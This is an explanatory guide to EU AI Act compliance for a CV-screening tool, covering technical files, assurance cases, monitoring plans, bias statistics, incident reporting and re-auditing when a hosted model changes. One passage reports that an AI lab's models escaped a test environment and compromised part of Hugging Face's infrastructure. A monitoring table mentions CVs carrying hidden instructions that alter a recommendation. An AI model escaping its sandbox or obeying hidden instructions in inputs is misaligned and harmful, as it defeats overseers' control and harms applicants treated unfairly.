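The firm must keep the file for ten years after release. The Act requires operating logs to be kept for at least six months, so if a result in the file depends on a log, the firm should copy the relevant extract into the file. If the firm used personal data on ethnic origin to test for bias, it has to delete them long before the ten years are over. It can keep the counts, the test program and a description of the sample. Before deleting the data, it should check that an outsider could follow the calculation from these alone.

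### What the organisation must have in place

The technical file describes the product at one point in time. The quality management system required by Article 17 should keep that description accurate. Suppose the tool passes its tests in May, and in July an engineer changes one sentence in the model's instructions. Unless a procedure requires the engineer to report the change, the person who keeps the file may never hear about it.

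The article lists 13 aspects that the provider must cover in written policies, procedures and instructions. They include managing modifications, controlling design and testing, handling data, managing risks, reporting serious incidents, communicating with authorities, keeping records and setting out the responsibilities of management and staff. The provider must also cover resources, including security of supply. For the CV firm, this means deciding what to do if its supplier withdraws the model. A small firm may do this on a smaller scale, but must keep the rigour needed to make the product comply.

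CEN-CENELEC describes the new standard, EN 18286, as requirements and guidance for defining, implementing and maintaining such a system. BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) adds that the organisation must continually improve the system. The standard can help the firm decide who approves a change to the instructions, but the firm still has to work out how large a difference between men and women it will accept.

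### One complete chain

An assessor should be able to start from a legal requirement and reach the evidence for it, or start from a number and find out why the firm measured it. With invented results, a complete chain for the CV tool could look like this:

| Link | Entry in the file |
|---|---|
| Legal requirement | Article 9: reduce risks to fundamental rights to an acceptable level; test against thresholds set in advance |
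| Risk | R-01: the tool rates an applicant lower because the CV shows that she is a woman |
| Treatment | T-03: software removes names before the CV reaches the model |
| Test | F-07: 1,000 pairs of CVs that differ only in the remaining signals of gender. Pass if the 95% confidence interval for the difference in recommendation rates lies within ±3 percentage points |
| Result | The tool recommended only the man in 41 pairs and only the woman in 35. Difference 0.6 points, interval −1.1 to 2.3. Pass |
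| Exact version | Tool 2.4, instructions 31, name filter 1.8, model settings, the model identifier that the supplier's service returned, fingerprint of the test data |
| Date | Threshold approved on 3 May 2027, test run on 18 May 2027 |
| Responsible people | The engineer who ran the test, the colleague who checked it and the manager who accepted the remaining risk, all by name |

The entry needs two dates to show that the threshold came before the result. The fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that a program calculates from a file, and any edit to the file changes it. The firm can fingerprint its instructions and test CVs but not a model that runs on somebody else's servers, so it has only a name and a date for the most important component.

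If the engineers replace name filter 1.8 in June, the test result applies to a version the firm no longer sells. They then have to repeat the test or record why the result still holds for the new version.

The threshold of three percentage points is the entry most open to challenge. It corresponds to 24 of the 800 women who apply each month, and a difference in treatment due to gender alone is hard to defend at any size. But a confidence interval narrows only with the square root of the sample size, so a limit of one point would require about nine times as many pairs. If the firm chose three points partly because it couldn't prepare 9,000 pairs, the firm should record that in the file.

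The test data need their own record. Article 10 sets quality criteria for datasets, but for systems developed without training a model, these apply only to the test data. The firm has to document where its test CVs came from, which groups they cover and what is missing, whether or not a tool built on a rented model counts as such a system.

### Assurance cases

Every link in the chain can be in order while the conclusion is wrong. An assurance case is meant to expose this by setting out a claim, the argument for it, the evidence and, in the better versions, the known objections. Engineers have long used such documents, under the name of safety cases, for railways, aircraft and nuclear plants. For test F-07, a short one might read:

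- **Claim:** In normal use, signals of gender in a CV change the tool's recommendation rate by less than three percentage points.
- **Argument:** The pairs differ only in those signals, the CVs came from employers who use the tool, and the firm tested the version it sells.
- **Evidence:** The test report, the record of the test data, and the outside auditor's repetition of the test.
- **Objections:** The model may have recognised the pairs as a test. The testers may have overlooked a signal. The average may hide a larger difference for one type of job.

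The engineers could partly answer the objection about recognition by mixing the pairs with ordinary applications, and could answer the one about averages by reporting results for each type of job with enough CVs. They can't prove that they thought of every signal, so that objection remains.

On a checklist, an assessor would tick that the provider had tested for gender bias. Checklists are quick, they keep people from forgetting a topic, and two assessors can easily compare their answers. Unlike a tick, an assurance case shows whether the test supports the conclusion, but it takes much more writing and reading. Paul and Nandy mention a 2024 attempt by Momcilovic and colleagues to use assurance cases, among other tools, to argue that a language model is robust enough for the AI Act. Paul and Nandy object that this approach clarifies what to verify but doesn't automate the work. The Act doesn't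 require an assurance case, so a small firm could reasonably use Annex IV as a checklist for the whole file and write assurance cases only for the severe risks in its register.

The main worry about safety cases is that people who have to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made this criticism in 2011. A Nimrod, a British military aircraft with a safety case, had exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review of 2009 found that the people who wrote the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway.

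Haddon-Cave nevertheless wanted to keep the method. He recommended shorter documents and the name "risk cases", so that authors would start from what could go wrong. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's version, Assurance 2.0, requires authors to search for "defeaters", or reasons the argument might fail, and to record how they dealt with each. Defenders can also point out that checklists offer no protection, since the same company fills them in.

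These replies work only if somebody who doesn't profit from the claim looks for objections. Under internal control, nobody outside the firm is required to do that. The firm could give its outside auditor the draft case in June and ask for reasons the claim is false, for a fee that doesn't depend on the answer.

### A machine-readable format

The chain for F-07 fits in a table, but a product with 60 tests and monthly releases has too many links to update by hand. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues, 2026) therefore adapts OSCAL, a format from the US standards institute NIST for recording security controls and the results of checking them. The US government's approval programme for cloud services requires OSCAL.

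OSCAL already has document types for lists of controls, test plans, results and corrective actions. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues added 16 properties. Some specify the metric to calculate, the threshold to apply and whether a failure stops the release or only triggers a warning. Others link the check to a risk, its treatment and the company's policy. Three record why the threshold is defensible, what remaining risk is acceptable and whom the company consulted. While developers train or run a model, their software carries out the checks, fingerprints the data and lists the software packages in use. If a check fails, the software opens a corrective action.

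The credit scoring trial used 1,000 old German loan records and five checks. Four passed, and the one for age failed with a ratio of 0.286 against a threshold of 0.50, so the software opened a corrective action as intended. The medical trial applied the format to a downloaded model that marks 105 anatomical structures in CT scans. It produced 37 results broken down by age and gender, but the paper doesn't give their values. This trial is closer to the CV tool because the model came from elsewhere, but the researchers could fingerprint the model's parameters.

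Both trials show that the software can produce valid files. No authority or outside assessor tried to use them, and language models are left for future work. Cilla Ugarte founded the company that develops the software.

### A gender ratio on both sides of its threshold

Problems can also go unnoticed in a technical file. In the credit trial, the paper's results table gives a gender ratio of 0.818, which passes the 0.80 threshold, but its text gives 0.787, which fails. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but the figures can be reconstructed.

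For the lower ratio, the text gives "positive rates" of 35.16% for women and 27.68% for men. UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019) lists 700 good and 300 bad credits. The overall rate must lie between the two groups' rates, so these must be rates of *bad* credit, which is 30% overall. Dividing the men's rate by the women's gives 0.787. The rates of good credit are 64.84% for women and 72.32% for men, a ratio of 0.90.

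The higher ratio also appears in Venturalitica's *Full Lifecycle*, a walkthrough of the same software, where the program takes gender from a column called "Personal status and sex". The data's original description in the UCI Machine Learning Repository shows that the column combines the two, with categories such as divorced or separated men. Of the 50 people in that category, 30 had good credit (60.0%), compared with 402 of 548 single men (73.4%). These are the lowest and highest rates in the column, and dividing the lower by the higher gives 0.818. The software therefore almost certainly compared two groups of men.

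| Groups compared, by their original labels | Outcome counted | Ratio | Against 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divorced or separated men with single men | Good credit | 0.818 | Pass |
| Men with women | Bad credit | 0.787 | Fail |
| Women with men | Good credit | 0.90 | Pass |

None of the three is a sound measure of gender. The UCI Machine Learning Repository warns that the widely used version of the data has severe coding errors. Single men share a code with women who are not single, so nobody can recover a person's sex from the column.

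The results file was still valid, because validation checks only whether a file follows the format. The property for justifying the threshold was filled in with a US hiring guideline, which is a weak reason for a limit on European loans. The paper also places the medical software under point 5(a) of Annex III, which covers public benefits, although AI in medical devices belongs under Annex I. A format check would not catch this error, because a link to the wrong provision is still machine-readable.

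An outsider can find these mistakes because the data and the walkthrough are public. For F-07, the firm should likewise record which groups it compared, how it identified them, which outcome counts as favourable, what formula it used and where the data came from. An assessor could not tell from "Gender ratio: 0.82, pass" which calculation the firm had done.

### Checks that run with every release

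Governance-as-Code, the framework Paul and Nandy use to discuss the credit chatbot described earlier, turns Articles 9 to 15 and some related duties into 43 criteria that a program can mark as pass or fail. The criteria cover data origin (7), output monitoring (5), human oversight (7), robustness (9), risks (8) and logs (7). Some checks run before release, some determine whether a release may go ahead, and others run while customers use the product. Each result goes into a store where an assessor can look it up by article.

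The framework requires providers to declare their thresholds openly. For robustness, the threshold is

τ = max(τ_floor, τ_baseline − δ),

where τ_baseline is the pass rate that the provider reports in its technical file, δ is the largest drop it will tolerate and τ_floor is a minimum based on the state of the art. If the CV firm reports that its tool resists 97% of known attacks, tolerates a drop of three points and sets the floor at 90%, the tool has to resist 94%. An assessor can dispute each of the three numbers. But a firm that reports a modest baseline gets an easier test, so the floor has to be well chosen.

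Paul and Nandy compared the criteria with a manual audit of two unnamed commercial systems. Both methods found the same eight problems in a financial advice chatbot. One was that weekly updates to the chatbot's documents had raised its rate of invented content from 3.2% to 7.1% in six weeks, and nobody had reassessed the chatbot. The manual audit took 72 hours. The automated audit took 18, including 14 that people spent reviewing failures. Both methods also found the same four problems in a system that writes marketing texts.

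Saving three-quarters of the time would matter to a small firm, but two systems are a small sample. The comparison excludes the time spent writing the criteria and doesn't count false alarms. It is also unclear whether the people who applied the criteria already knew what the manual audit had found.

One of the eight findings depends heavily on how the statistical target is defined. The chatbot gave 12,000 answers a day, and staff reviewed 50 of them. The program flagged this as far too few to detect a 5% deviation in quality with 95% confidence. If that means a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad answer when 5% are bad, 59 answers are enough, and the staff were close. If it means estimating the share of bad answers to within five percentage points, they needed about 370. An assessor can't tell which meaning the provider intended if it declares only "5%" and "95%".

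### Evidence that a manager can read

The person who approves a release often can't read the test logs. At the bank BNP Paribas, Quériaux and colleagues saw engineers bring summary slides to review meetings, where nobody could examine the numbers. When a reviewer asked why a model had scored 0.50 for disclosing that it was an AI, somebody had to search a 209-line log for the ten answers behind the score.

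The VERA dashboard, which displays COMPL-AI results, lets a reviewer click on a score to see the benchmarks and a sample answer behind it. Each exported document identifies the test run, so a later reader can check whether a figure belongs to the version in question. VERA also marks results for which it had to substitute a simpler test.

In a study, ten participants each answered six factual questions from the raw files and six similar ones with VERA. The mean time fell from 56 to 30 seconds with VERA, and participants got more answers right. Everyone did the two conditions in the same order, so practice may explain part of the gain. Most participants were research staff, but the dashboard is meant for people such as compliance reviewers. The study measured how well people find facts, and nobody knows whether they also make better decisions about releases.

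The dashboard combines several benchmarks into one score per requirement, so participants had trouble telling how much the tests covered. Its headline figure is a weighted average of security (35%), toxicity (25%), privacy (20%) and robustness (20%). It leaves out fairness, so a manager at the CV firm who looked only at the headline figure would miss the most important risk. The firm would need different weights, though removing the headline figure would be better.

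### One test in three frameworks

Customers may also ask the firm about ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI in an organisation, or the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, which is voluntary and has four functions called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. The firm can use the same test report for all three, but it supports a different statement in each:

| Framework | Where F-07 fits | What it helps to show |
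|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Article 9, testing against thresholds; Annex IV, point 2 | This version of the tool meets part of the requirements |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Control A.6.2.4, verification and validation | The company has a testing procedure and followed it |
| NIST framework | Measure 2.11, fairness and bias | The company evaluated a fairness risk that it had identified |

Such tables save work but are easy to get wrong. For example, Cilla Ugarte and colleagues' mapping links the examination of data for bias to Measure 2.6, which is about safety, and labels control A.6.2.4 "activity records". Somebody who knows each framework should check the table before the firm copies it into 60 test records.

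Even a correct table doesn't make the frameworks interchangeable, because they differ in legal status, in what they govern and in what they mean by risk (Dhiman, 2026, *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*). ISO/IEC 42001 applies to an organisation's processes. A certificate is typically valid for three years, with annual audits, and the CV firm could have obtained one before it started writing the tool. The certifier would check whether the firm has and follows a process for assessing how its AI affects people, but wouldn't establish that tool 2.4 treats women fairly. The AI Act requires evidence about that specific product and its purpose.

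The certificate still has some value, because a firm with working procedures for testing and change control is more likely to have a file that matches its product. An employer choosing between two vendors could reasonably take the certificate into account, but it should also ask for the test report.

### What automation cannot decide

Software can check every night whether a test ran, whether the result met the threshold and whether the version in the file is the one on sale. People tend to be careless with this kind of work, so the firm should automate as much of it as possible.

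Paul and Nandy leave the classification of the product to people because it is a legal judgement. Their framework also doesn't cover quality management, the conformity assessment procedure or registration. The OSCAL extension leaves out the organisation's duties. Its software can confirm that the property for stakeholder consultation contains a reference, but not that the firm consulted any job applicants.

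A program also cannot decide whether 24 women a month is an acceptable limit, or whether an open objection is serious enough to delay the release. These decisions affect people who have no say in them, and the firm needs a named manager who can explain them to an authority.

Text generation makes it easier to skip this step. In its walkthrough, Venturalitica promises to take users from installation to an Annex IV document in about 15 minutes, with a language model drafting the text from the recorded results and citing them as proof of compliance. In the credit example, a well-written draft could still present the ratio of 0.818 as evidence of equal treatment of women. Whoever signs the CV firm's declaration should first pick ten numbers from the file at random and trace each one back to the data.

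## Monitoring the application after release

The technical file for the CV tool describes how the tool behaved in tests. In normal use, it will process vacancies and applications that were not in those tests, and recruiters may develop habits that the testers did not predict. The AI Act therefore requires automatic logs, monitoring by both the employer and the firm, and reports of serious incidents.

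### Duties and time limits

| Article | Who | Duty | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | The firm | Build the tool so that it records events automatically | Throughout the tool's life |
| 26 | The employer | Monitor the tool and keep the logs under its control | At least six months for the logs |
| 26 | The employer | Stop using the tool and inform the firm and the authority if normal use may present a risk | Without undue delay |
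| 26 | The employer | Tell the firm, then the authority, about a serious incident | Immediately |
| 72 | The firm | Collect and analyse data on the tool's performance under a written plan | Throughout the tool's life |
| 73 | The firm | Report serious incidents to the authority | 15 days at most, less in some cases |

Articles 72 and 73 concern high-risk systems, and the rules that make a hiring tool high-risk don't apply until 2 December 2027. Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank, accordingly gives that date for incident reporting. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* still gives the earlier date of 2 August 2026. The 2026 amendment postponed parts of Chapter III, but Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX.

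*Article 72*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, requires the firm to collect data "actively and systematically", so it can't just wait for complaints. The amendment made the Commission's template for the monitoring plan voluntary, but the plan is still compulsory and belongs in the technical file. According to the recitals, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the change lets providers tailor monitoring to their own organisation.

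The employer's monitoring also depends on the firm. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* requires deployers to monitor a system based on its instructions for use, which the provider writes. If the firm doesn't ask employers in those instructions to count how often recruiters overrule the tool, few will.

### What to log

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* requires logs that help people identify risks and substantial modifications, support the firm's monitoring and let employers monitor the tool. It specifies minimum contents, such as the start and end of each use, only for remote biometric identification, so the firm has to choose what to record for a hiring tool.

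The appliedAI Institute recommends recording inputs, outputs, timestamps, expected outputs and changes that users make. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that logs of inputs, outputs, model versions and errors are not enough when people and AI work together. It attributes many serious failures to unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercises. In the case of the CV tool, a log could show that a recruiter accepted 60 assessments in an afternoon, but not whether the recruiter opened any of the CVs.

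For each application, the firm could log the time, the type of vacancy, the versions of the tool and its instructions, the model identifier that the supplier's service returned, the assessment and the recruiter's decision. It should also log whether the recruiter opened the CV before deciding. A yes or no for each CV, reported by team, is probably enough to detect when recruiters have stopped reading CVs. Timing every click would reveal more but would also let employers watch their staff closely.

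### A monitoring plan in six steps

1. **Choose signals.** For each severe risk in the register, the firm picks something that it or the employers can count every month.
2. **Set a baseline.** The firm uses its test results and the first months of normal use, and records which period it chose.
3. **Set alert levels.** A warning starts an inquiry. An alarm requires a manager to decide whether the tool stays in use.
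4. **Assign reviewers.** They need time, access to the logs and somebody to call who can pause the tool. The person who wrote the model's instructions shouldn't review complaints about them.
5. **Decide the response.** The firm writes down beforehand what it will check, by when, and what employers should do in the meantime.
6. **Record the alert.** The record includes the data, the finding, the decision and the responsible person, even if the alert turned out to be harmless.

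With invented baselines, the plan might contain these signals:

| Signal | Monthly measure and baseline | Warning | Alarm | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input changes | 5% of CVs in Polish | 7% | CVs in a language that the firm never tested | Engineer |
| Output quality | At most 1% of summaries with an invented fact that could change the recommendation | 4 in a random sample of 100 | 4 or more in two successive samples | Engineer and a recruiter |
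| Unequal outcomes | Equal recommendation rates for men and women | Gap of 4 percentage points | Gap of 6 points | Compliance lead |
| Overrides by staff | Recruiters overrule 8% of assessments | Below 6% or above 10% | Almost no overrides by a whole team | Employer's head of recruitment |
| Complaints | Two a month | Five | One credible report of discrimination | Compliance lead |
| Security events | 10 CVs flagged for hidden text | 20 | One hidden instruction that changed a recommendation | Security specialist |

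Changes in the input can explain changes in other measurements. If a new customer brings many Polish CVs, the overall error rate may rise even though the tool treats each kind of CV as before. The firm would still have to act, because more applicants would receive poor assessments.

Checking the monthly sample of 100 summaries takes about eight hours, at five minutes each. If the true error rate rises from 1% to 5%, the sample has a 74% chance of reaching the warning level that month. If the rate only doubles to 2%, the chance is 14%. A firm that wants to detect small increases has to check more summaries or combine results from several months.

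The firm should set upper and lower alert limits for the rate at which recruiters override the tool, because a fall can also mean that recruiters have stopped reading the tool's recommendations. It should measure the gap between men and women in both the tool's recommendations and the recruiters' invitations, because recruiters can narrow or widen it.

Complaints may become more informative than they were in New York, where the city received only two, because Article 26 requires employers to tell applicants that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them. But applicants still can't see how the system treated anyone else, so a month without complaints is weak evidence that it is fair.

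The response to an alarm also has to be practical. If the tool stops, somebody has to read the applications, and 2,000 CVs a month at three minutes each take 100 hours. An employer without that staff time has a strong reason to dismiss the alarm.

### How large a gap the firm can detect

Every month, 1,200 men and 800 women apply. Even if the tool treats everyone alike, their recommendation rates will differ a little by chance. The standard error measures the typical size of that variation:

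SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂],

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants. If the tool recommends 30% of men and 24% of women, the standard error is about 0.020, or two percentage points. The gap of six points is therefore about three standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap that large, in either direction, in roughly one month out of 370.

Smaller gaps take much longer to find. The number of months needed for 80% power, with a two-sided test at the 5% level, is

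m = (1.96 + 0.84)² × SE² / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where SE is the standard error for one month. Rounded up to whole months, the results are:

| True rates, men and women | Gap in standard errors after one month | Power with one month of data | Months for 80% power | Fewer women recommended in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% and 24% | 3.0 | 85% | 1 | 48 |
| 30% and 27% | 1.5 | 31% | 4 | 96 |
| 30% and 28.5% | 0.7 | 11% | 15 | 180 |

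The last column compares the number of women recommended with the number who would be recommended at the men's rate. A small gap can affect more women than a large one before anyone notices it. Monthly monitoring therefore can't replace the matched-pair tests, which need far fewer CVs to detect a direct response to gender.

The plan sets the warning level at two standard errors and the alarm level at three. If there is no true difference, the firm still has a 43% chance of at least one warning in a year, but only a 3% chance of an alarm. A lower alarm level would cause more false alarms, and people who investigate several false alarms may start to ignore alarms altogether. At the chosen level, a true gap of six points has only about a 50% chance of setting off the alarm in a given month, but an 88% chance of doing so at least once in three months.

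The firm can also test each four-month period as a whole to find gaps of about three points, and investigate if the gap exceeds two points. It should run that test only once, at the end of the period, because testing the accumulated data every month and reacting to the first significant result raises the chance of a false alarm from 5% to about 13%.

These calculations assume that applicants are independent and that the gap varies only by chance. But vacancies come in batches, and a month with many openings for drivers will look different from one with many for nurses. After six months or so, the firm should compare the alert levels with how much the gap has varied.

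### Whether the tool caused the gap

As in the tests before release, a gap between two groups of real applicants doesn't show why it arose. Suppose the month's applicants applied for two kinds of job:

| Job | Men who applied | Men recommended | Women who applied | Women recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technician | 750 | 270 (36%) | 200 | 72 (36%) |
| Office staff | 450 | 90 (20%) | 600 | 120 (20%) |
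| Both | 1,200 | 360 (30%) | 800 | 192 (24%) |

The tool recommended men and women at the same rate for each job. The overall gap arose because most women applied for the office jobs, where the tool recommended a smaller share of applicants. In another month, equal overall rates could hide a gap in both jobs.

The breakdown doesn't fully rule out bias in the tool either. The office jobs may have had more applicants per vacancy, or the firm's instructions may undervalue office experience. Men and women who apply for the same job can also differ in qualifications, for example if an employer's advertisement attracts experienced men but mostly inexperienced women.

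After an alarm, the firm should first divide the figures by type of vacancy and check when the gap began. If it appeared on the day the firm changed its instructions or the supplier changed the model, that suggests the software is the cause. The engineers can then repeat the matched-pair test on the current version. The firm can also ask recruiters to assess a sample of the same CVs without the tool. If their choices show a similar gap, the groups of applicants may differ, or the recruiters and the tool may both favour the same group.

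### Data that the firm doesn't have

The employer knows who applied, whom it invited and whom it hired, but the firm may see only the CV and the assessment. Article 26 requires employers to inform providers "where relevant", which the two parties could interpret differently. The contract should therefore require the employer to give the firm monthly counts of applicants, recommendations and invitations by gender and type of vacancy.

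These counts are much more useful when the firm combines them across employers. If ten employers each received a tenth of the applications, a gap of six points would be less than one standard error for any of them, and each could truthfully report finding nothing unusual.

Article 4a restricts who may calculate rates by ethnic origin. Employers may not pass such data on, so an employer would have to calculate the rates itself and send the firm only totals, for groups large enough that no individual can be identified. The article allows employers to do this but doesn't require it, and they must delete the data, which makes it hard to follow a trend over several years. These limits don't apply to gender, so the firm can monitor it more easily.

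The employer finds out how well an applicant performs in the job only months after the application, if at all. Someone who applies in January may start work in April and finish a six-month probation in October, by which time the employer may already have deleted the January log. The firm and the employer should keep the relevant entries longer if data protection law allows it. Even then, they will not find out how the rejected applicants would have performed.

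Recruiters can partly fill this gap by reading a random sample of low-rated CVs without seeing the rating. In the example, the tool doesn't recommend 1,448 of the 2,000 applicants. If recruiters read 50 of those CVs and would invite five of the candidates, the tool probably misses about 145 suitable people a month. The 95% interval runs from about 60 to 310, so the firm should combine several months of samples before relying on the figure. Sampling also gives those five candidates another chance of an interview.

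The model provider may notice failures in its service before the firm does, but it sees only the traffic that reaches its own servers. If another company hosts the model, the provider may not see requests sent to that company. It also doesn't know what recruiters decided. The firm relies on the notification clause in its contract to learn about faults in competitors' hiring tools.

### Reporting a serious incident

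Article 73 sets the following limits, counted from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident:

| Incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Most serious incidents | 15 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Widespread infringement, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |

These are outer limits, and the firm must report as soon as it has established a causal link between the tool and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It may send an incomplete report first. The report goes to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred, and that authority must take appropriate measures within seven days. If the model provider sold its own CV tool, it would report to the AI Office instead.

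For a hiring tool, the most likely serious incident is a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, such as the ban on sex discrimination. The Commission published draft guidance and a reporting form in September 2025 (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). According to Taylor Wessing's (2025) summary of the draft, a breach counts as a serious incident only if it significantly interferes with protected rights on a large scale. The guidance was due in August 2025, but Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* describes the final version as unpublished, and Latvijas Banka's page still listed it as a draft after the 2026 amendment.

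A gap of 30% against 24% probably doesn't have to be reported on its own, because differences between the applicants may explain it. If the matched pairs then show that the tool marks women down, the firm has good evidence of a causal link, and 48 women a month add up to 576 a year. It is unclear whether that counts as a "large scale", but the firm would take a considerable risk if it relied on a threshold that appears only in a draft to justify not reporting.

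The deadline could also be two days instead of 15 if the fault counts as a widespread infringement. The Act defines that term largely by harm to people in several member states, so a discriminatory fault in a tool sold across the EU might qualify. The firm should therefore decide beforehand who will run the matched pairs after an alarm and how quickly, and keep a half-completed report form ready.

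If an employer notices a problem and tells the firm ten days later, only five of the 15 days may remain. Under the draft guidance, the employer's duty to inform the firm "immediately" means within 24 hours, and the firm could put the same limit in its contracts.

After reporting, the firm must investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the tool in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. An engineer who discovers the fault will want to fix the instructions at once, so the procedure should tell them to first pause the tool and save the current version and logs.

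There is little experience with such reports. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) describes how OpenAI informed the AI Office after its models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That incident happened during a model provider's internal test, and it is not yet clear how national authorities will treat a report about unfair hiring.

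### How well monitoring works in practice

*LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviews 122 studies and 12 laws, standards and guidance documents on who is accountable for harm from applications built on language models. It divides safeguards into four layers: the model and its origin, the application's own controls, human oversight, and governance with a way to obtain redress. It concludes that safeguards are most mature near the model and least mature in human oversight and monitoring after release, where legal duties are most specific.

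Their own ratings only partly support this conclusion. They rate logging and the retrieval of supporting documents as highly mature, and oversight and governance as medium. But they give the lowest ratings to watermarks and detailed records of how each output was produced, which belong to the two layers nearest the model. The evidence for a weakness in oversight is better, since most studies tested it under simulated conditions and few measured how often people overrule a system in real use. The CV firm therefore can't look up a normal override rate and has to establish its own.

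The review ends by proposing the Layered Accountability Architecture Framework (LAAF). Under LAAF, an organisation sets limits in advance on measures such as override rate, failed-retrieval rate and drift. Human reviewers handle any breach, and if they can't resolve it, the organisation opens an incident record. Chaturvedi and colleagues don't specify the limits, and they describe LAAF as a synthesis that nobody has validated. They also incorrectly state that the high-risk duties have applied since August 2026.

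Manufacturers of medical devices already monitor their products under other EU legislation and may add the AI Act's elements to that system, but hiring software firms and their customers usually have to start from scratch. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, points out that most mid-sized companies have rules on how long to keep records but often can't prove that the rules cover a particular AI system, or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs. A hiring software firm can easily check this by asking an employer for the log of one job application from five months ago.

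## Repeating the audit when the underlying model changes

The firm with the CV tool can leave its own software untouched for a year and the tool's behavior can still change, because the model runs on another company's servers. The test results in the technical file would then no longer describe the tool being sold. Monthly monitoring could take months to reveal this, so the firm needs other ways to notice that the model has changed, and a plan for which tests to repeat.

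### Version drift and product drift

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of change. One is version drift, in which the provider keeps the same model but serves it differently, for example with new safety filters, default settings or infrastructure. OpenAI says that it changes its infrastructure configuration a few times a year and that this can affect the output of an unchanged model. Anthropic documented a case on 1 July 2026, when it redeployed Fable 5 with the same parameters and a new safety filter.

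Product drift occurs when the provider replaces, redirects or retires the model behind a name. On 8 October 2026, eight weeks after releasing Gemini 3.7 Flash, Google announced that requests for it now went to Gemini 3.8 Flash. The old name still worked, so customers' software would have kept running without an error message.

Providers usually publish a date for product drift, at least in a changelog, but rarely for version drift. A customer who notices odd results often can't tell which has happened.

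### The same audit three times in 13 months

Facchini ran the same audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026 to find out how long an audit result lasts. The audit used an invented task in which a prompt told the model to act as a venture capitalist, described a start-up and its founder, and asked whether to invest and how many euros.

Within each comparison, only the founder's name and university varied. The 36 names signalled gender and one of six origins, such as French or Han Chinese. Three of the six universities were elite (Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua) and three were not (Utah, Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology). Facchini sent each of the 216 combinations 25 times per run, for 5,400 calls per run and 248,400 over all 46 runs.

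Of the four models in the first audit, only GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name a year later. Google and Mistral had retired their models, and the hosting company Together AI had withdrawn DeepSeek's from the access route that Facchini used. Both audits of GPT-4.1 sent byte-identical prompts to the same pinned identifier. The table shows four of the nine effects that Facchini measured. Each is the difference in the average amount divided by the standard deviation, and 0.2 is conventionally considered a small effect.

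| Effect on the amount, GPT-4.1 | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite rather than non-elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Female rather than male founder | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French rather than white American name | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Chinese rather than US university | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |

The premium for an elite university fell from about €17,000 to €13,000, and the premium for French names disappeared. A joint test of all nine effects gave p = 0.005, so a difference this large between the two years would be rare if nothing had changed.

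The evidence for any single effect is weaker. Answers about the same founder name resemble each other, so the stricter analysis treats the 36 names, rather than the 5,400 calls, as the independent units. In that analysis, none of the nine individual changes was significant after correction for multiple testing. Facchini also compared the two 2026 runs only one effect at a time, so no joint test measures how much the whole pattern varies over five weeks.

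The cause is also unknown. OpenAI may have changed how it served the model or replaced it, and the 2025 records don't include the model name the server returned.

Other models were less steady. The elite premium of Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks, although the model's identifier did not change, and this rise remained significant after the stricter correction. The premium of GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 0.34 to 0.17 over the same period, but it had also moved from 0.27 to 0.42 between the two halves of a single run. The CV firm should therefore run its most important tests several times, on different days, before it releases the tool. Otherwise it won't know whether a different result next year is unusual.

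### Persistent bias, outdated measurements

The elite premium was positive in all sixteen runs with the original start-up, across models from five providers, and ranged from 0.17 to 0.88. When Facchini tested six different start-ups with six models, the premium was significant in 33 of the 36 combinations. All three exceptions came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

The bias also took different forms. DeepSeek's 2025 model funded founders from elite universities seven percentage points more often than others, and gave them about €30,000 more when it funded them. Its successor gave them only about €9,000 more but funded them 33 points more often. An auditor who checked only the amounts would have reported an improvement. An auditor who checked only the CV tool's ratings could make the same mistake if a new model gave men and women similar ratings but put more men just above the shortlist cut-off.

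Facchini calls the resulting theory evidence anchoring. How long an audit result stays valid depends on whether the measured property belongs to one model or to a whole class of models, and on who decides when the model changes. If the whole class shares a bias and the provider controls the model, the evidence about the bias becomes outdated when the provider changes the model, even though the bias persists. The theory suggests either auditing the class rather than one model or giving the accountable company control over which version it uses.

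The study covers only this combination out of the theory's four, and Facchini developed the theory after collecting the data for the first two audits. Facchini also chose the elite premium because it was large and present in every model, so its persistence is weak evidence that other biases persist. The premium for French names, for example, didn't last a year in the same model. In three of the four comparisons between a model and its successor, the two were tested a year apart. Only OpenAI's two models ran on the same day, and the change in the elite premium between them wasn't significant after correction.

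If the CV firm finds a bias in one model, it has good reason to look for it in the next, but a pass doesn't justify skipping the test when the model changes.

### How much notice providers give

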